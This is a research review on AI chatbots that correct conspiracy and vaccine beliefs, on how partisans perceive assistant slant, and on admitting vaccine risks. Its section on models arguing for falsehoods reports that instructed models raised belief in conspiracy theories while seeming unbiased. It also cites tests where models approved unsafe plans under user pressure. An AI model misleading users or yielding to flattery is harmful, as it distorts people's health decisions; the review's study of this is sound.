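Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline in the first experiment. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking people who suspected a plot behind 9/11 to think of the victims. These conversations averaged fewer than one specific, checkable claim, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

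The researchers also had a model rate the tactics in the AI's opening messages. Belief fell further when those messages relied more on evidence and when they cited more sources and experts, while efforts to build rapport made no difference. These are only correlations, and the No Facts instruction removed facts, sources and precision together, so the study can't show which of them matters most. But the results give no sign that citing experts puts conspiracy believers off.

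Short answers also seem to be enough. The Concise replies had about half as many words as the baseline and a third fewer claims, but worked at least as well. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. An assistant could therefore achieve much of the effect in its first reply, as long as the user has explained why they hold the belief.

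The first experiment was too small to detect modest differences. The researchers would probably have noticed a drop only if a version lost more than half of the baseline effect. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, but the true result could be anything from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 2.5. Those people had also read that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, so the experiment does not show how they would have reacted to a warning that it was biased.

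Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly. In the second experiment, 23% of those who started above 50 were below 50 after the full conversation, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

### Trust in AI, party and the kind of belief

The dialogues work better on people who trust AI, but they also work on people who trust it less. Costello, Pennycook and Rand combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. The treatment effect was 10.7 points among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average and 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above. The researchers also cite a 2025 experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which the AI's arguments worked about as well when people thought they came from a human expert.

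The second experiment had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The effect was an estimated 4.5 points smaller among Republicans, with a margin of error of almost 6 points, so the true difference could be zero or as large as 10 points. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) pooled a larger set of data from four similar experiments with 3,996 Americans and found no reliable link between people's politics and how far the AI moved them. This looks like parallel persuasion, at least for conspiracy theories in general.

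There is less evidence about health beliefs, because few participants chose one. In *Just the Facts*, only 15 of 2,188 participants chose a theory about harms from COVID-19 vaccines. Among the 14 who received an evidence-based version of the dialogue, belief rose by 5.6 points on average, but that is far too few people to conclude that dialogues backfire on vaccines. Belief in a faked moon landing fell by about 21 points. It would be risky to expect the same for vaccines, because a parent who doubts a vaccine still has to decide about their own child, and some government officials now share those doubts.

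### When little evidence exists yet

An assistant has less evidence to offer about a new outbreak or drug scare than about a decades-old conspiracy theory. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested AI dialogues in the days after two shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 Americans who suspected a conspiracy in the first shooting and 1,042 who suspected one in the second. Participants either discussed their theory with the AI, read a list of the known facts, or talked with the AI about something else.

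Compared with the unrelated conversation, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 points after Kirk's killing, roughly half the effect in the *Just the Facts* experiment with GPT-5.2. Both times, it lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list of facts did. Republicans initially held the conspiracy beliefs more strongly, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that the effect differed by party. In the Trump case, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the AI used fewer facts and more often urged people to wait for information, asked what evidence would change their minds, and recommended credible sources.

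After the Trump shooting, people became less sure of their own theory but did not trust the official explanation any more than before, though in the Kirk case that trust rose by 5 points. Someone might likewise give up a false belief about a vaccine and continue to distrust the CDC, which would still be a good result for an assistant.

A dialogue with an AI probably corrects only the belief discussed, though the evidence is mixed. People who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the AI were less likely than the others to think that the truth about a second attempt, two months later, would stay hidden. But people who had discussed Kirk's killing were just as suspicious as the others about a later church shooting in Michigan, although they scored 3 points lower on conspiracy beliefs in general. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*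 (2025) concludes that people do not come away better at judging claims for themselves.

### A vaccine chatbot against official reading material

Experiments on conspiracy theories measure beliefs, but public health agencies also want to know whether people will vaccinate. In *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom to different groups. Each parent had a child old enough for the HPV vaccine who had not received it or whose vaccination status was unknown. One group saw no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material about the vaccine. The rest chatted for about three minutes or more with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to encourage vaccination. It used either its default style, with long replies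 and bullet points, or a shorter conversational style.

Immediately afterwards, parents in every group that received information thought they were more likely to vaccinate their child within a year than parents who received none. The effect was 0.53 standard deviations for the written material, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the conversational one. *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the paper and analyses 930 parents. It reports gains of 7 to 10 points for the chatbots on a 100-point scale, from an average starting point of 28.

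The chatbots' effect had faded by the 15-day follow-up, but the written material still raised intentions by about 7 points at 45 days. Neither increased the share of parents who reported that their child had been vaccinated or the share who clicked on a link for pharmacy appointments.

At 45 days, the written material was clearly ahead of the conversational chatbot, but the earlier version of the paper reports no such lead over the default chatbot, so the results do not quite prove that reading works better than talking. Neither false statements nor brevity seems to explain why the chatbots did no better. A clinician who checked 50 replies found all of them accurate, and the chatbots wrote about 620 words per conversation, roughly the length of the official text. One possible explanation is that parents typed only about 67 words each. A parent with few questions may learn more from a text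 that covers all the main points than from a chatbot that relies on them to raise concerns.

The official text came from the kind of body that many parents distrust, yet it raised parents' intentions to vaccinate. Sehgal and colleagues found no sign that trust in public health institutions or in AI changed how parents responded, although the trial was too small to rule this out. HPV vaccination is less politically divisive than COVID-19 vaccination, so the result may not apply to a vaccine the parties are arguing about.

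The comparison explains why this trial looks less promising than earlier ones. Sehgal's team describes another American experiment, by Xu and colleagues, in which GPT-4 Turbo raised parents' intentions by about 4 points more than a CDC brochure did. But parents had to spend only one minute with the brochure, and they spent an average of 12 with the chatbot. Sehgal's team required at least three minutes with either, which could overstate the effect of the CDC material. Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* (2026) reports that the researchers accept that parents outside a trial might not read a CDC page for that long.

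### Why a chatbot raised uptake in China

A trial in China did find a change in behaviour. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave parents of girls in 90 school classes two weeks' access to a chatbot built on GPT-4. Parents in another 90 classes received only the usual local promotion. By the end, 7.1% of the chatbot group had had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the other group. Most of these parents had only booked an appointment; 17 of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group had a daughter who received a dose, compared with 1 of the 1,377 in the other group.

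| | United States, Canada and United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|
| Parents at the start | Average intention to vaccinate of 28 out of 100 | 73% willing to vaccinate |
| Use of the chatbot | One session of about three minutes or more | Open access for two weeks, with a reminder every four days |
| Comparison | No message, or official text for at least three minutes | Usual local promotion, with no added reminders |
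| Main outcome | Stated likelihood of vaccinating within 12 months | Vaccination or a booked appointment |
| Result | Chatbot no better than official text; no increase in reported vaccination | 7.1% vaccinated or booked, against 1.8% |

The length of the conversations doesn't explain the difference, since the Chinese parents typically logged in once and stayed for about three minutes. But the parents were very different. Most of those in China were already willing to vaccinate, and the chatbot did not significantly change their willingness or their confidence in the vaccine. It did lead more of them to ask a health professional about the vaccine, 49% in the chatbot group compared with 18% of the others. Its database covered prices, clinics and how to book, which would help a willing parent more than a reluctant one.

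The reminders may also have contributed by keeping the vaccine on parents' minds, since researchers sent the chatbot group a link every four days and sent the others nothing. A group that received the same reminders with a link to an official web page would have shown how much the chatbot itself added. The result may not apply where the vaccine is free and schools give it routinely, because these parents had to pay for it and the version most of them wanted was scarce.

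*Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (2025) reports a trial in Hong Kong with 177 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. For five weeks, they had either an online course and a chatbot or weekly links to government websites. The researchers found no significant effect on vaccine hesitancy, their main outcome. Just afterwards, the chatbot group was more ready to be vaccinated and trusted the government more, by about half a standard deviation each. However, the trial was small, and the researchers removed what they call the top 30% of outliers from the data, so those gains need confirming.

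### Models can argue people into false beliefs

A model can use the same method to argue for a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then told a model to argue either for or against it and allowed it to lie. With the standard version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against it. The two effects were about equal, even though a fact-check found that 91% of the theories in these experiments were false.

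People were also poor at noticing which kind of AI they were talking to. In an experiment with a version of GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards, people rated the arguments for the conspiracy theory as stronger than the arguments against it, and learned more new information from them. They rated the AI arguing for the theory and the AI arguing against it as equally unbiased. An assistant's credibility with its users is therefore no evidence that it is accurate, and a developer who measured only credibility could reward a model that misleads people.

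Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments prevented some of the damage. It then raised belief in the theory by just 4.6 points when arguing for it, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against it. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. In the experiment without safeguards, a second conversation that rebutted the false claims also helped, leaving people believing the theory less than they had at the start.

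Newer models differed widely when told to promote a theory. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. All four models have since been replaced, so this ranking is out of date, but GPT-5.2's results show that a capable model can resist such instructions.

Accurate statements can still mislead, which is probably why the instruction to be truthful did not fully remove the effect. An assistant could accurately list thousands of deaths reported after vaccination without mentioning that people can file a report whether or not the vaccine caused the death. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) cites research in which vaccine-sceptical content with no factual errors did 46 times as much to increase scepticism as content flagged as misinformation.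 That figure presumably reflects how many people saw each kind of content as well as how persuasive it was. Even so, checking an assistant's claims one by one would miss much of what misleads people about vaccines.

### The more persuasive the model, the less accurate

A model that tries hard to persuade tends to make more errors, even without permission to lie. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to change the minds of 76,977 British adults on political issues. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to tell the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence. This moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under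 the other instructions.

The researchers then estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. It would also make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation instead of 5.6, and 29.7% of them would be inaccurate instead of 16.0%. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average combination.

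The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. The errors seem more likely to be a by-product of making so many claims so quickly. If so, a developer could remove them without making the model much less persuasive.

The success of the Concise version in *Just the Facts* suggests that correcting a specific belief does not require so many claims. A political opinion, such as whether to raise a tax, can rest on dozens of considerations, and each new fact may shift it a little. But if a mother believes that vaccines cause autism mainly because of her nephew, an assistant that addresses that reason well has little to gain from adding 20 more claims, any of which could be wrong.

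### Answering a question and setting out to persuade

An assistant that sets out to persuade starts with a conclusion and looks for arguments to support it, while one that answers a question follows the evidence, even if the user turns out to be right. Their replies may be almost the same when the user's belief is plainly false, but they differ when the user is partly right, which is common. In the first experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, the baseline AI was instructed to argue against every theory. When the researchers had a model with web search judge those theories, it rated 70% as false or mostly false, 19% as mixed and 7.5% as plausible or mostly true.

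A father might say that the MMR vaccine gave his friend's daughter a seizure and must therefore damage the brain. An assistant instructed to promote vaccination might play down the seizure or suggest that it was a coincidence. An assistant that was only trying to answer him would agree that the vaccine can cause a fever, which occasionally sets off a seizure, and then explain that these seizures are frightening but very rarely do lasting harm.

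The experiments give a health assistant little reason to prefer persuasion. In the Just-the-Facts version, the researchers told the AI to describe the evidence and explain which claims were true or false, and belief fell by about as much as when they told it to persuade. The chatbots in the HPV trial were told to encourage vaccination and did no better than a text that parents could read. Persuasion could also reduce trust, because a user who discovered that an assistant had been trying to change their mind could reasonably wonder what it had left out.

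An assistant that answers still has to keep to the evidence when the user objects. In the tests by Joy and Farhan, many models approved of unsafe plans once a user mentioned a good personal experience. The models in the debunking experiments had instructions on what to argue or explain, which probably helped them keep to the evidence. Most people use assistants without such instructions, and none of these experiments shows how well an ordinary assistant would do with someone who is sure that a vaccine is dangerous.

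What a user needs also depends on how they feel about the vaccine. Someone who is already willing to get it may be helped more by a price, an address and a way to book than by further evidence of safety, as the parents in China apparently were. If a user still disagrees after two or three exchanges, they have heard the main evidence, and the assistant can state its conclusion once more, offer to help them prepare questions for a doctor, and leave the decision to them.

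## What happens when people think the assistant takes sides?

Most people in the debunking experiments probably had no strong view about whether the AI favoured a political party. More users are likely to form one, because politicians now accuse assistants of bias and users themselves perceive a political slant in answers, whether or not it is there. Americans of both parties see a liberal slant in most assistants' answers to political questions. In one experiment, warning people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less effective at correcting a mistaken belief they held. Neither finding comes from medical questions, so applying them to health takes some guesswork.

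### How partisans rate the same answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall measured how politically slanted Americans perceive AI models' answers to be. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers, according to Harrison (2025), *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*. The judges compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a total of 180,126 ratings.

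On 18 of the 30 questions, readers saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. People with strong views tend to see even balanced coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. That could explain the Republican ratings, but not why Democrats saw a slant towards their own party.

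Readers perceived the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's. On average, they rated Google's and DeepSeek's models as indistinguishable from neutral. Elon Musk's company xAI promotes its output as unbiased, but its models had the second-strongest perceived slant. Hall reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that in a later run, on models released by late summer 2025, xAI's Grok seemed the most left-wing of all. Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five major models.

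An answer can seem slanted without containing anything false. When asked whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba replied that abolition promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and readers saw it as left-leaning. They rated a Google model's answer, which gave strong arguments from both sides, as neutral.

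The researchers also told the models to take a neutral stance. The new answers used words such as "balance" and "complex" more often, and readers found them less slanted and of higher quality. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. Readers said they would be more likely to consider using a model that answered this way.

Hall found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. But people may not choose the assistant whose answers they rate highest. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall mentions research suggesting that users prefer chatbots that share their political views, even though these leave them less informed.

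Some models from 2026 still leaned left. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post test of six models, in which 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. Both models now have successors, but the gap between these two results suggests that developers can avoid one-sided answers.

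### The closest evidence on health

Westwood and colleagues asked about policy rather than medicine. Of the topics Harrison lists, only transgender rights is close to health care, and Hall describes the questions as having no clear right answer.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is slightly more relevant to health because its 20 issues include abortion and government health coverage. The researchers took questions from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry, and collected answers from five models. They also had GPT 5.4 write one-sided answers, and balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. Then 7,434 Americans stated their position on four of the issues and rated one answer on each.

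The table shows average approval across all 20 issues. A score of 0 means strong disapproval, 0.5 is neutral and 1 means strong approval. The columns group people by their position on the issue, not by party.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
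| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT 5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |

Four of the five default answers pleased the liberal side more. Both sides approved of the balanced answer nearly equally, and each liked it almost as much as an answer that argued for that side's view.

Abortion and health coverage, the two issues closest to health, were among those where opponents found it hardest to approve of the same answer. Still, on every issue at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. The researchers attributed such large drops to people who objected to any mention of the opposing view.

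Answers to charged questions also got lower approval than answers to neutral ones. Someone who asks why doctors are poisoning children may be harder to satisfy than someone who asks whether a vaccine is safe, even if they belong to the same party.

Stray and colleagues deliberately left out questions of fact, where their balanced format could create false balance. They expect that seeking approval from both sides would push models towards accuracy, because readers would object to misleading arguments, but they have not tested this.

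According to Harrison, Hall warns that readers may not see a correct answer as neutral, and that even the tone of someone who sticks to the facts may seem biased to them. Hall's team plans to test questions on which the facts are clear. Nobody can say how much slant Republicans or Democrats see in answers about vaccines until people from both parties have rated the same answers.

### Warning people that the assistant is against them

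Ratings of anonymous answers capture only the slant readers see in the text. An assistant also has a reputation, which can affect people before they read its answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026.

Each person held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers chose beliefs that did not all suit one party. People rated how strongly they agreed with the belief, discussed it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds, and then answered the same questions again. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence.

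Before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of four groups:

| Group | What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | A waiting screen | 1.20 |
| General warning | AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and are helpful tools, not the final word | About the same as with no warning |
| Light party warning | ChatGPT's training data leans towards the other party's sources, which may bias its answers | 0.93 |
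| Strong party warning | The light warning, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.86 |

In the strong warning, Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated to Democrats, and they saw a photograph of Altman with Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic Speaker of the House. Democrats read that Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him at the White House with Trump. The facts and photographs were real, so a politician or news site could easily spread the same message.

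The strong warning reduced ChatGPT's average effect by 28%, with a plausible range of 16% to 40%, leaving nearly three-quarters of it. The light warning reduced the effect by 23%. With no warning, 34.4% of people gave up their belief completely, compared with 22.1% after the strong warning.

The general warning made no measurable difference, so the notice under many chat windows that AI can make mistakes is probably harmless. People seem to react when they hear that the mistakes favour the other party. Most of the damage came from the claim about training data, since the details about Altman added little.

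The pattern was similar in both parties. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but either party warning made the two groups about equally likely to think so. The strong warning appeared to reduce persuasion more among Democrats, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The researchers also found no sign that the effect depended on how strongly people identified with their party, how much they trusted AI, or how much they thought they knew about the topic.

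To see why the warnings worked, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words people typed and had another model compare the transcripts in pairs. They thought people might stop making an effort, dismiss what ChatGPT told them, or argue back. People who saw the strong warning wrote more, argued more, and showed little sign of withdrawing from the conversation. Afterwards they rated ChatGPT as less persuasive and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

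A user who argues with an assistant can help it by revealing their reasons. But many models gave way under this kind of pressure in Joy and Farhan's tests. A user who suspects an assistant of bias may therefore give its first answer less weight and then talk it out of that answer.

People seem to mind partisanship in an AI more than persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did little harm, though they had also read that it was neutral. People may accept an argument from an AI that openly disagrees with them if they don't think it is working for the other party.

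All six topics were economic, so applying these results to health is an inference. The loss could be larger for questions about COVID-19 vaccines, which many people connect with a party, and smaller for questions that few people see as partisan, such as whether a fever after vaccination is dangerous. The timing was also artificial, because people saw the warning just before one short conversation. Real users might have heard it weeks earlier and forgotten it, or might hear it every day.

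### Rewording text to remove slant

A developer might try to reduce perceived slant by changing an answer's wording. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this on ten opinion headlines and their short descriptions from MSNBC, a left-leaning news channel. They chose the headlines that conservatives had trusted least in an earlier test.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotional words in headlines with milder ones. For example, it changed "attack" to "criticism" and "license" to "permission" in the headline "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". The 176 Republicans who read a mixture of original and reworded headlines found the reworded ones no more trustworthy and no less biased than the originals.

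In the second experiment, the model could rewrite whole sentences in a style closer to that of conservatives. The same headline now described Trump's "stance" as "viewed as permitting discrimination". This worked better, raising trust among 176 conservatives by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale and lowering perceived bias by a similar amount. Trust also rose slightly among 172 liberals, so the new wording did not put off the channel's natural audience. The effect was largest among people who trusted the media least, which is encouraging for an assistant that has to reach suspicious readers.

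The researchers also tested whether AI could predict these reactions. They had models simulate readers, each with the age, sex, race and attitudes of a real participant. The table shows the change, in points on seven-point scales, for real conservatives and for those simulated by o3-mini.

| Change | Real conservatives | Simulated conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Milder words: trust | +0.05 (could be chance) | +0.27 |
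| Milder words: perceived bias | −0.09 (could be chance) | −0.44 |
| Recast sentences: trust | +0.37 | +0.54 |
| Recast sentences: perceived bias | −0.34 | −0.96 |

All six models the researchers tested predicted that milder words would work. Three also wrongly predicted that recasting the sentences would annoy liberals. A developer who relied on these simulated readers would have switched to milder words, which did nothing for real readers. Hall likewise found that models often disagree with people about how slanted other models' answers are. The simulations used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to check their predictions against real readers.

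Recasting sentences can also change what they claim. When other conservatives compared the headlines with the originals, they judged that a factual claim had changed in 38.1% of comparisons for recast sentences and 24.0% for milder words. In the headline about the Civil Rights Act, for example, a statement about what an order does became one about how people view it.

Milder wording may take little away from an opinion headline, but it can remove the main point of a medical answer. "Vaccines do not cause autism" would become something like "many scientists view vaccines as not causing autism". A suspicious parent might find that easier to accept, but it wrongly suggests that the question is still open. An assistant can safely drop insulting labels such as "anti-vaxxer", though milder words alone may not persuade anyone. It should still state the finding as definitely as the evidence allows.

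### Kennedy's embrace of AI and the reaction to it

AI is becoming a political issue in American health care, but its supporters and critics do not divide neatly by party. On 29 September 2026, Kennedy told a summit of the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) movement that AI would free Americans from "medical tyranny" by letting them fact-check medical advice. *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026) reports his promise that officials who tell people to trust the experts would never dominate them again. *RFK Jr. Wants You to See A Chatbot Not Your Doctor* (2026), a critical account from the advocacy group Defend Public Health, quotes his claim that AI can give a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country".

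*RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that doctors soon objected to Kennedy's claims about AI. Zeke Emanuel, a cancer specialist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Kennedy misunderstands the technology. Emanuel argued that AI draws on the medical literature, so people who consult it are getting medical expertise. Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, agreed with Kennedy that AI will give patients more insight into their health, but expected it to support doctors' recommendations more often than Kennedy's contrarian views. Defend Public Health objected that Kennedy was undermining patients' trust in their doctors.

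An HHS spokesperson replied that Emanuel had described only one narrow use of AI. The spokesperson said Kennedy wants people to use AI to understand their health data, compare that data with the evidence and make better decisions with their doctors. That is more modest than a promise to free people from experts, and many doctors would probably accept it.

Some of Kennedy's own supporters were unhappy for a different reason. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the summit's sponsors, who paid up to $300,000 and in many cases received speaking slots. Robert Malone, a vaccine sceptic who served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, called this "classic pay-to-play" and complained that the doctors and patients who built the movement had no place there. Moms Across America, founded by a former member of Kennedy's presidential campaign staff, is campaigning against the pollution, water use and electricity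 use of AI data centres. *MAHA Goes Digital* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, describes Kennedy's plans for AI and health data as an "Algorithmic Medical State".

These supporters suspect that AI serves corporations. Showing them that an assistant treats both parties fairly would not address that suspicion, just as a doctor accused of taking drug-company money could not rebut the accusation by showing that they had voted for both parties.

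The charge that assistants are "woke", meaning socially progressive, comes mainly from other figures on the right. Trump has made it often. In July 2025 he signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which led to rules on measuring bias. Musk blames "woke" training data. Democrats have their own complaints, according to DiGiuseppe and Robison. Some point to racial and gender bias in AI output, and political donations by AI companies and their executives have helped inspire a "QuitGPT" campaign among left-wing organisers. Critics could use the sponsorship of Kennedy's summit against OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way as the photograph of Altman with Trump.

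### Can an assistant keep a reputation for neutrality?

Suppose a mother takes Kennedy's advice and asks an assistant to check what her pediatrician told her about MMR and autism. The assistant will almost certainly agree with the pediatrician. She may decide that her doctor was right after all, or that the drug companies have influenced the AI too. None of these studies observed people in this situation, so it is unclear which reaction is more common.

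In the study by Stray and colleagues, people rated balanced answers as almost as fair as answers that took their own side, with a difference of at most 2%. This gives some reason for optimism, since many people can evidently call an answer fair when it does not simply agree with them. But a balanced answer still presents their view respectfully, while an accurate answer about autism has to tell the mother that the claim is false.

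An assistant's reputation also seems to carry over from one subject to another. The light warning described ChatGPT's politics in general, but it weakened ChatGPT's arguments about specific questions such as trade deficits. A user who has watched an assistant argue for higher taxes might therefore be less likely to believe it about measles. This gives developers a practical reason to present both sides on questions of values, even if they care only about health. They would probably lose little approval by doing so, since balanced answers lost less than 10% of the approval that one-sided answers got from the people who agreed with them.

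On questions of fact, leaving the answer to the reader can make an assistant look foolish. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Musk's memes had done more harm to society, and it answered that each person should decide. Google quickly fixed the problem. Leaving the autism question to the reader would be just as evasive.

Within weeks of its launch, America.gov's answers had given both political sides something to dislike, which shows how hard it is to please a side while answering factual questions. Its early answers contradicted Trump on many points, according to ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). Paul Offit, a pediatrician and vaccine expert cited by Defend Public Health, accuses it of giving false and biased information about vaccines.

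An assistant is more likely to keep its reputation if it applies the same standard to claims from either side. That means telling a Democrat that the evidence on puberty blockers is weak as plainly as it tells a Republican that the evidence on MMR and autism is strong. It should not look for unwelcome facts just to seem balanced, because the evidence will not always contradict both sides equally. Most users see only their own conversations, so they may never learn that the assistant also disappoints the other side.

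When a user accuses it of bias, an assistant should take the charge seriously, because on political questions there is some truth in it. If someone objects that it would defend vaccines because it learned from liberal media, it might reply:

> That's a fair question. In surveys, both Republicans and Democrats have seen a liberal lean in many AI answers about politics. But whether the MMR vaccine causes autism doesn't depend on political values. Researchers compared the medical records of more than 650,000 Danish children and found no more autism among those who had the vaccine than among those who hadn't. If you've seen a study that found the opposite, I can compare the two with you if you tell me which one it was.

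The reply admits what the ratings show and moves the discussion from the assistant's politics to evidence the user can check. DiGiuseppe and Robison did not test a reply like this, so it may not restore the persuasiveness that an answer loses after a warning. If the user still thinks the answer is political and has offered no new evidence, the assistant should not soften it, because softening it would give the user good reason to think the first answer was a political position.

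## Does admitting risks and uncertainty cost trust or earn it?

People who suspect an assistant of taking sides may watch whether it admits anything that counts against its conclusion. Health officials have long been nervous about such admissions. A father who hears that a vaccine can cause seizures may decide against it. But if an official tells him only that the vaccine is safe, and he then learns about the seizures from a neighbour, he may stop believing the official and doubt the next vaccine too. In most experiments, mentioning risks and uncertainty did not make a message less trusted, and sceptical readers sometimes trusted it more. However, bad news about a vaccine does discourage some people from having it.

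### Vague, open and persuasive messages

Petersen, Bor and colleagues, in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), tested descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine on more than 13,000 people, half American and half Danish. Some descriptions were vague and reassuring, with phrases such as "sufficiently effective" and "acceptable" side effects. Others gave specific facts that were neutral, favourable or unfavourable (for example, that the vaccine was less safe than a flu vaccine).

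Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* reports that openness increased support for the vaccine when the facts were neutral or positive and reduced it when they were negative. Vague reassurance also reduced support, lowered confidence in the health authorities and encouraged conspiracy theories. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, read the results as showing that openly stated bad news reduced people's willingness to be vaccinated barely more than vagueness did. So an official with bad news gains little support by being vague and loses some trust.

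Petersen argues that people who hesitate because of a stated risk have a reason that officials can discuss with them. That seems right, but the experiments did not test whether such a discussion wins people back. The claim that openness will help in the next health crisis is also an inference from how much people trusted the authorities at the time.

*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared two texts about COVID-19 vaccines during a real vaccination campaign. In April 2021, 1,959 British adults under 50 who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine each read one of the texts. The persuasive text, adapted from the National Health Service website, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without saying how common they were. The balanced text presented vaccination as a choice. It gave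 a typical trial's results and the frequency of common side effects, said that nobody knew how long immunity would last, and corrected rumours about DNA and fertility.

On a seven-point scale, people rated the persuasive text 5.28 for trustworthiness on average and the balanced text 5.39, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ either.

In a second experiment, 1,034 people read about a new nuclear power station. Readers trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70), but those who read the persuasive text were more supportive of building the station. A developer who tuned an assistant to change minds could therefore make users trust it less without noticing.

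### Readers who start out sceptical

The averages in the vaccine experiment don't show how readers' responses varied with their existing views. Before reading, people rated how safe and effective they thought the vaccines were, from 1 to 7. Those who scored below about 5.1 trusted the balanced text more. Only those above about 6.6, 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy. For a firm sceptic who scored 2.6, the researchers' model implies that balance added roughly 0.4 points of trust. This is a small gain, but officials nervous about admitting risks would expect a loss. Sceptics also felt less angry at the balanced text and mentally argued with it less.

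The balanced text was nearly twice as long as the persuasive one and differed from it in many other ways, so the experiment cannot show whether sceptics responded to the risk figures, the respect for their choice or the rebuttal of rumours. Length probably does not explain the result, because sceptics also trusted the balanced text more in the nuclear experiment, where the two texts were similar in length.

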